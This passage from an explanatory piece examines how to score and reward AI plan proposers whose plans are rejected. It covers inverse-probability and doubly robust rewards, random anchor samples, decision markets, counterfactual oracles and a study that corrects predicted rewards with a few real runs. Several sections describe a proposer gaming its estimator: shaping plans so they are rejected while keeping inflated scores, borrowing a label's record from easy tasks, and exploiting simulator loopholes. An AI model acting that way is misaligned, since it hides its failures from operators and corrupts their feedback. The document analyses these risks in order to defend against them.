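| Two selectors or a cut-off | The selectors' decisions and the results | One per job | Through the selectors' habits |
| Calculation from later events | The plan's written terms | One, if written in advance | None, unless the plan changes events |
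| Expert panel | The whole text, unless edited | Few, because experts are expensive | Through the proposer's reputation |

The two sources of scores hardest for a proposer to exploit are calculations from later events and real results weighted by the inverse of each plan's recorded probability of being selected. Persuasive writing may get a plan selected more often, but the weighting then reduces the reward for each success in proportion. These sources are also the least able to score an ordinary individual plan that was rejected.

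Language-model forecasts are probably the most exposed, because they can score any plan, cheaply, from text that the proposer wrote.

If the estimator sees only a plan's steps, the proposer has less room to exploit it through wording, but can still exploit it through the choice of steps. Keeping the estimator private limits the number of attempts, but over many rounds the proposer can still gradually learn from its rewards what the estimator favors. In the society experiment, the trained model never saw the simulator's list of actions or the rules for their effects, yet it found most of the known loopholes with 60 scored plans per setting.

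### Proposers that shape the record

Paying for rejected plans can make it profitable for a proposer to be rejected. Suppose a plan's true success rate is Y, the estimator gives it a score of S, and the selector picks it with probability p. If the proposer earns the real result when the plan runs and S when it doesn't, its average reward is

pY + (1 − p)S

When S is higher than Y, lowering p raises the reward. The simple outcome model gave B a 60% success rate on hard migrations, but the true rate is 30%. If the selector ran B's plans on a fifth of these jobs, B's average reward would be 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.54. If the selector never ran them, the average would be 0.60.

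Training could therefore teach B to write plans for hard servers that the selector would reject but that keep the features the outcome model uses. The log would then contain no failures to correct the model, and B would continue to earn 0.60. If the selector had run 40 of the plans, about 28 would have failed, and the operator would have seen that 60% was much too high. B doesn't need to understand any of this, because training reinforces the plans that earn more.

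The doubly robust score removes this incentive as long as p is above zero and the operator records it correctly. The proposer receives S when its plan isn't carried out and S + (r − S)/p when it is carried out with result r, so its average reward is Y for any such p. At p = 0 the correction never applies and the reward is S again. If the operator carries out a small random share of rejected plans, p stays above zero.

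A proposer can also raise its scores by building up a good record for a label on easy tasks, then using the label on hard ones. Suppose an outcome model predicts success from whether a plan is phased, and the proposer uses phased plans on easy servers, where 95% succeed. If it then labels its plans for hard servers as phased too, the model gives each rejected plan a score of 0.95. Refitting the model won't correct that score while the selector keeps rejecting those plans. The operator can reduce the problem by including the server's difficulty in the model, but only if the log contains phased plans on hard servers.

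The society experiment and the ANYmal audit couldn't reveal this behaviour because their simulators stayed fixed while the policies trained. Dann and colleagues let a policy choose the data used to update the simulator, but they rewarded it for exposing the simulator's errors. A proposer rewarded with the simulator's score instead benefits from keeping the log free of evidence that would correct errors in its favour.

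## Running a random sample of rejected plans

A proposer can keep an inflated score if nobody runs the plans that would show it is too high. To prevent this, the operator can run a small random sample of the rejected plans, called an anchor sample. Unlike the other methods, this gives real results for any kind of plan the operator is willing to run, including kinds that every selector would reject.

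In the migration example, the operator draws 10 of the 200 hard migrations at random and uses B's plan on them. Three succeed, which suggests a success rate of 30% on hard migrations. The estimate for "always use B" is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. This happens to be exactly right, and the operator did not have to assume anything about how B would do on hard migrations.

It is also imprecise. Ten runs leave a standard error of 14.5 percentage points on the hard migrations, and 80 runs leave one of 3.4 points on the routine ones. Weighted by the two groups' shares of the jobs, they give

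√[(0.2 × 0.145)² + (0.8 × 0.034)²] ≈ 0.04

B's lead over A is also 0.04, so the operator can't be confident that B is better. Four times as many runs in both groups would halve the error.

Ten runs are more useful for detecting a bad estimator. Self-normalised weighting implied that B succeeds on 90% of hard migrations, in which case a sample of ten would contain three or fewer successes only about once in 100,000 samples. The outcome model implied 60%, which would produce so few successes about 5% of the time. The sample therefore rules out the first figure and casts doubt on the second.

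A's plan would have succeeded on about five of the ten migrations, so the sample costs the operator about two failed migrations.

The operator has to run whatever plan the lottery picks. If engineers skip the ones that look hopeless, the sample will overstate B's success rate. Staff who know that a plan was rejected may also carry it out half-heartedly, so it is better not to tell them which plans the lottery chose. The Swiss refugee trial took the same precaution with its placement officers.

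### Paying by inverse probability

The operator can also use the lottery to reward proposers without an estimator. It runs each rejected plan with a known probability p and uses importance weighting, so the proposer's reward is the result divided by p if the plan runs and zero if it doesn't. Suppose p = 0.05 and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A success then earns a reward of 20. If the plan has a 30% chance of succeeding, the proposer gets that reward in 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of cases, so its average reward is 0.30, the plan's true value.

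This method uses no model that a proposer could exploit, so a proposer can raise its average reward only by writing plans that work better.

The drawback is noise, since the payment in this example has a standard deviation of 2.4, eight times its average. Suppose one proposer's plans succeed 30% of the time and another's 40%. For the difference in their average rewards to reach two standard errors, the operator would need about 5,500 rejected plans from each proposer, about 275 of which would run. If every plan ran, 180 from each would be enough. The difficulty therefore comes mostly from running so few plans, and only slightly from the payment formula.

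The doubly robust score from the previous section, which starts from the estimate S and adds (r − S)/p if the plan runs, can reduce the noise, but only a little when nobody can predict which plans will succeed. Even if S is exactly 0.30 for every plan with a 30% chance of success, the standard deviation falls only from 2.4 to 2.0. An estimator helps more when it can recognise plans that are sure to fail. If it sets S to 0 for a plan that names the wrong database, that plan's score is always 0, so it adds no noise.

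Doubly robust rewards also need large penalties. Suppose a proposer finds a way to get a score of 0.95 for plans that succeed only 10% of the time. It receives 0.95 whenever the lottery doesn't select its plan, which is 19 times out of 20. If the plan runs and fails, it receives 0.95 − 0.95/0.05 = −18.05. These penalties bring its average reward down to 0.10. Developers often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable, and that would undo the correction. If the lowest possible reward were 0, the proposer would receive 0.91 on average for these plans, compared with 0.83 for an accurately scored plan with a 60% success rate.

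### Why every option needs a chance of being run

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in forecasting the results of different options. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts forecast the result of every option before the decision-maker picks one. Each expert's pay depends on how much they improved the forecast for the chosen option, and the forecasts for the other options are void.

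The payments use a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts earn the most on average only by reporting exactly what they believe. For example, one such rule scores a forecast as twice the probability it assigned to the outcome that happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities.

Even a strictly proper scoring rule can reward lying in a decision market. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns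 nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues solve this with a *decision scoring rule*, which accounts for how likely the decision-maker was to choose each option. The simplest version divides the score by that probability. Suppose the company picks the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest expert now earns 0.22 on average, because the company still tries solar in 10% of cases and pays ten times as much for the improved forecast. An expert who lies about wind also earns 0.22 for the solar forecast, but loses 0.32 on average for making the wind forecast worse.

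The division only works if every option has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that otherwise no scoring rule can make such a market strictly proper. Suppose the company will never choose wind, and two experts disagree only about wind. Any given report would earn both experts the same amount on average, so the same report is best for both. That report can't be honest for both, because they disagree.

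They compare the decision-maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never marks. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides the question's mark by that chance, a student's grade will on average be the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

### What the randomness costs

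Payments are divided by the probability of choosing the plan, so choosing a bad plan less often makes the payments for it larger. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as any plan's probability approaches zero. A budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each plan. If the largest payment before division is 1 and the budget is 20, each plan needs a probability of at least 5%. With eight plans, the decision-maker can then run the best one at most 65% of the time. A budget of 100 would allow 93%, and a budget below 8 would be too small for any lottery over the eight plans.

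The decision-maker must also be willing to carry out the lottery's choice. In another of the paper's examples, a project manager uses a market to choose between two software developers and must risk hiring the slower one. The paper acknowledges that this commitment is not credible, because managers want the faster developer.

The company can avoid the randomness by asking a single expert to recommend an option and paying them a share of the profit. The expert's interests then match the company's, so the company can always follow the advice. But the operator gets no honest forecasts for the options the expert didn't recommend. Chen and colleagues also leave open how to divide the reward among several experts, which the operator would still have to work out for its eight competing proposers.

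*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers another alternative, in which forecasters compete for a fixed total score, so one forecaster's gain is another's loss. If one of them gives the best option too low a forecast, the others can gain by correcting it. The operator can then choose the option with the best forecast and doesn't need a lottery. However, forecasts for options the operator doesn't choose can still be wrong, within limits that depend on the scoring rule, so the method may be enough to choose a plan but does not give reliable scores for rejected plans.

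### Forecasters whose answers nobody reads

A forecast can also change the outcome it describes. If a forecaster predicts that B's migration will fail, nervous engineers may stop it early and record a failure. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a forecaster that gains nothing from such effects. They were concerned that a very capable oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, might use its answers to manipulate people.

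With a *counterfactual oracle*, a random draw occasionally hides the AI's answer from everyone. An automated system then compares the hidden answer with the real outcome and rewards the oracle using a strictly proper scoring rule. When people do read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens next. The oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a diagram of causes and effects, in which the actual state of the world no longer influences the oracle's reward.

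Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not fall to zero, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast. A network rewarded for accurate published forecasts could settle on 10.5 for this company, which would be correct once published because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

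The oracle can answer a question about a plan only if someone carries out the plan when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about medical treatments, which someone must actually test when the answer is hidden. For migrations, the operator could hide the forecasts on a random 5% of jobs and choose the plans for those jobs by lottery. If the selector chose instead, the forecaster would never get feedback on B's plans for hard servers. Because the forecasts can't affect the lottery, an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule is enough, without dividing by the probability.

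*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the system's model of the world, so people can read every answer. But for a rejected plan, this variant depends on the model being accurate, so it has the same weakness as a simulator.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider plans that can run side by side, such as research projects. A funder could finance the project the oracle recommends and another drawn at random, then reward the oracle for the difference between their results. If recommended projects succeed 60% of the time and the average project 45%, the oracle's average reward is 0.15. This method doesn't work for two plans for the same server, because they can't both run.

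### Predicted scores corrected by a few real runs

Training a proposer takes thousands of scored plans, so rewards from a 5% lottery alone would usually be too noisy. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used predicted scores for most plans and real results for a few. Their agents wrote machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions. Running one program could take up to 20 minutes on its own graphics processor, but a language model could predict many programs' scores at once.

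The agents were versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The predictor was an untrained copy of the same model, which stayed unchanged while the agent improved. In each training step, the agent wrote eight programs for each of eight tasks. The reward for a program was its score minus the average of its group of eight. The researchers ran the programs in about 10% of the groups and also had the predictor score them, which gave pairs of predicted and real scores.

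They split a predicted score into three parts:

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

The noise is the part of the error that would average out over many predictions for the same program. Subtracting the group average removes any error shared by all eight programs in a group, but not errors that raise some programs' scores relative to others. If the predictor always scores neural networks 0.2 too high, training will push the agent towards neural networks even when simpler methods work better.

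Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained agent's average score can fall short of the best possible one. With real scores, the limit is a term ε(T), which shrinks as the number of training steps T grows, down to a level set by chance variation between groups. Predicted scores add two terms:

gap ≤ ε(T) + O(B²) + O(σ²)

B is the largest bias, and σ is the largest standard deviation of the noise. Smaller training steps reduce the noise term, but taking smaller or more steps does not reduce the bias term. Halving B cuts the bias term to a quarter of its size.

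To reduce the bias, the researchers fit a function that converts predicted scores into real ones and never gives a higher prediction a lower score. They first fit it after collecting 200 pairs, then refit it after every 64 more because the predictor's errors change as the agent changes. To reduce the effect of the noise, they give groups with real scores more weight in training when the converted predictions become less accurate.

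The table shows the agents' average percentile on the leaderboards of two sets of competitions that they had not trained on, MLE-Dojo and DSBench.

| Rewards during training | 4B agent: GPU-hours | 4B agent: MLE-Dojo / DSBench | 9B agent: GPU-hours | 9B agent: MLE-Dojo / DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 / 17.1 | – | 9.6 / 23.9 |
| Real scores only | 883 | 15.2 / 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 / 31.2 |
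| Predicted scores only | 269 | 12.9 / 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 / 28.0 |
| Both, without corrections | – | 13.5 / 25.3 | – | 16.8 / 29.5 |
| Both, with corrections | 286 | 16.4 / 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 / 32.8 |

Training on real scores took 3.1 and 3.4 times as much computing time as the full method. Without any anchors, the agents still achieved 56 to 71% of the improvement that real scores produced. Including the real results without the corrections added only 0.6 to 2.2 points. The bias correction alone added another 2.2 to 2.8 points, and the noise correction alone added 0.9 to 1.7. The real runs were therefore mainly useful for correcting the predictions for all the other programs.

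The full method also scored 1.2 to 3.1 points higher than training on real results. I wouldn't rely on that lead, because the results have no confidence intervals and the MLE-Dojo test has only 14 competitions. The anchors took surprisingly little compute, adding 17 and 19 GPU-hours, compared with more than 600 for running every group.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a robot policy in LIBERO, the physics simulator from the earlier comparisons. A vision model estimated progress from images, and the simulator's result for each attempt served as the anchor. The policy's success rate was 37.4% before this training, 38.3% after training on the simulator's results alone, 39.2% after training on the estimates alone, and 41.2% after training on both.

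### What the correction assumes

The bias correction can't reverse the order of two predictions, so if the predictor scores a worse program above a better one, the correction can at most make their scores equal. Suppose 100 anchor programs with a predicted score of 0.7 really score 0.6 on average, and another 100 with a predicted score of 0.9 use an exploit and really score 0.2. The correction will convert both predictions to 0.4, so the programs that use the exploit will get the same score as the ones that don't.

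The proof that the bias disappears excludes this case by assuming that programs with higher true scores never get lower predictions on average. That is close to assuming that no exploit exists, at least for a predictor whose errors depend only on the true score. The proof also requires real runs at every score level. If no programs run at some level, the correction there is a guess, and overlap has failed again.

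Yang and colleagues argue that their method falls back on real results when the predictions are poor. The fallback is only partial, because they cap the weight of a group with real scores at four times that of a group with predicted ones. If one group in eight has real scores, it contributes at most 4/11, or 36%, of each training step. At least 64% still comes from the predictions, however bad they are.

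### Plans that no lottery can include

Yang's agents could run any program in an isolated environment, where a failure did no damage. An operator can't do that with a plan that might destroy customers' data. The plans that are too dangerous to sample are often the ones that every selector rejects, so the log has no outcomes for them either.

Excluding a few cases may still leave enough evidence for a decision. Suppose the operator won't experiment on 50 of the 200 hard servers because they handle payments. A large sample of the other 150 shows that B succeeds on 30% of them. The value of "always use B" is then at least 0.72 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.765 and at most 0.815, so even the lower figure is above A's 0.74. If all 200 hard servers were off limits, the range would again be 0.72 to 0.92.

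Excluding plans from the sample also brings back the proposer's incentive to have plans rejected, because a proposer can write plans that look too dangerous to test and receive an estimator's score for them. Giving these plans no reward removes the incentive, but it also discourages bold plans that would have worked. The operator could test such a plan on a copy of the servers, but the copy is a simulator that a proposer can exploit.

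Slow results also limit this method. Yang and colleagues got a real score within minutes and could refit their correction throughout training. In the Swiss refugee trial, the main result took three years. If the migration operator runs ten rejected plans a year, it will need 20 years to collect the 200 pairs that Yang and colleagues required before their first correction. By then the proposers will have changed many times, and the early pairs will describe plans they no longer produce.

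A small sample can also miss a rare exploit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rejected plans exploit a flaw in the simulator. If the operator runs each plan with a probability of 5%, about 50 plans will run, and there is a 60% chance that none of the ten exploits will be among them. The operator can lower that chance without adding runs by choosing high-scoring plans more often, since an exploit is useful to a proposer only if it raises the score. If the operator runs each of the 100 highest-scoring plans with a probability of 20% and each of the rest with a probability of 3.3%, and all ten exploits are in the top 100, the chance of missing them all falls to 11%.

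The operator has to record both probabilities and weight the results by 5 for the high-scoring plans and by 30 for the others. Engineers should also find out why any high-scoring plan failed. Two or three failures among 20 plans could be bad luck, or the failed plans could share a flaw that the simulator missed, and the operator can't tell which from the success rate alone.
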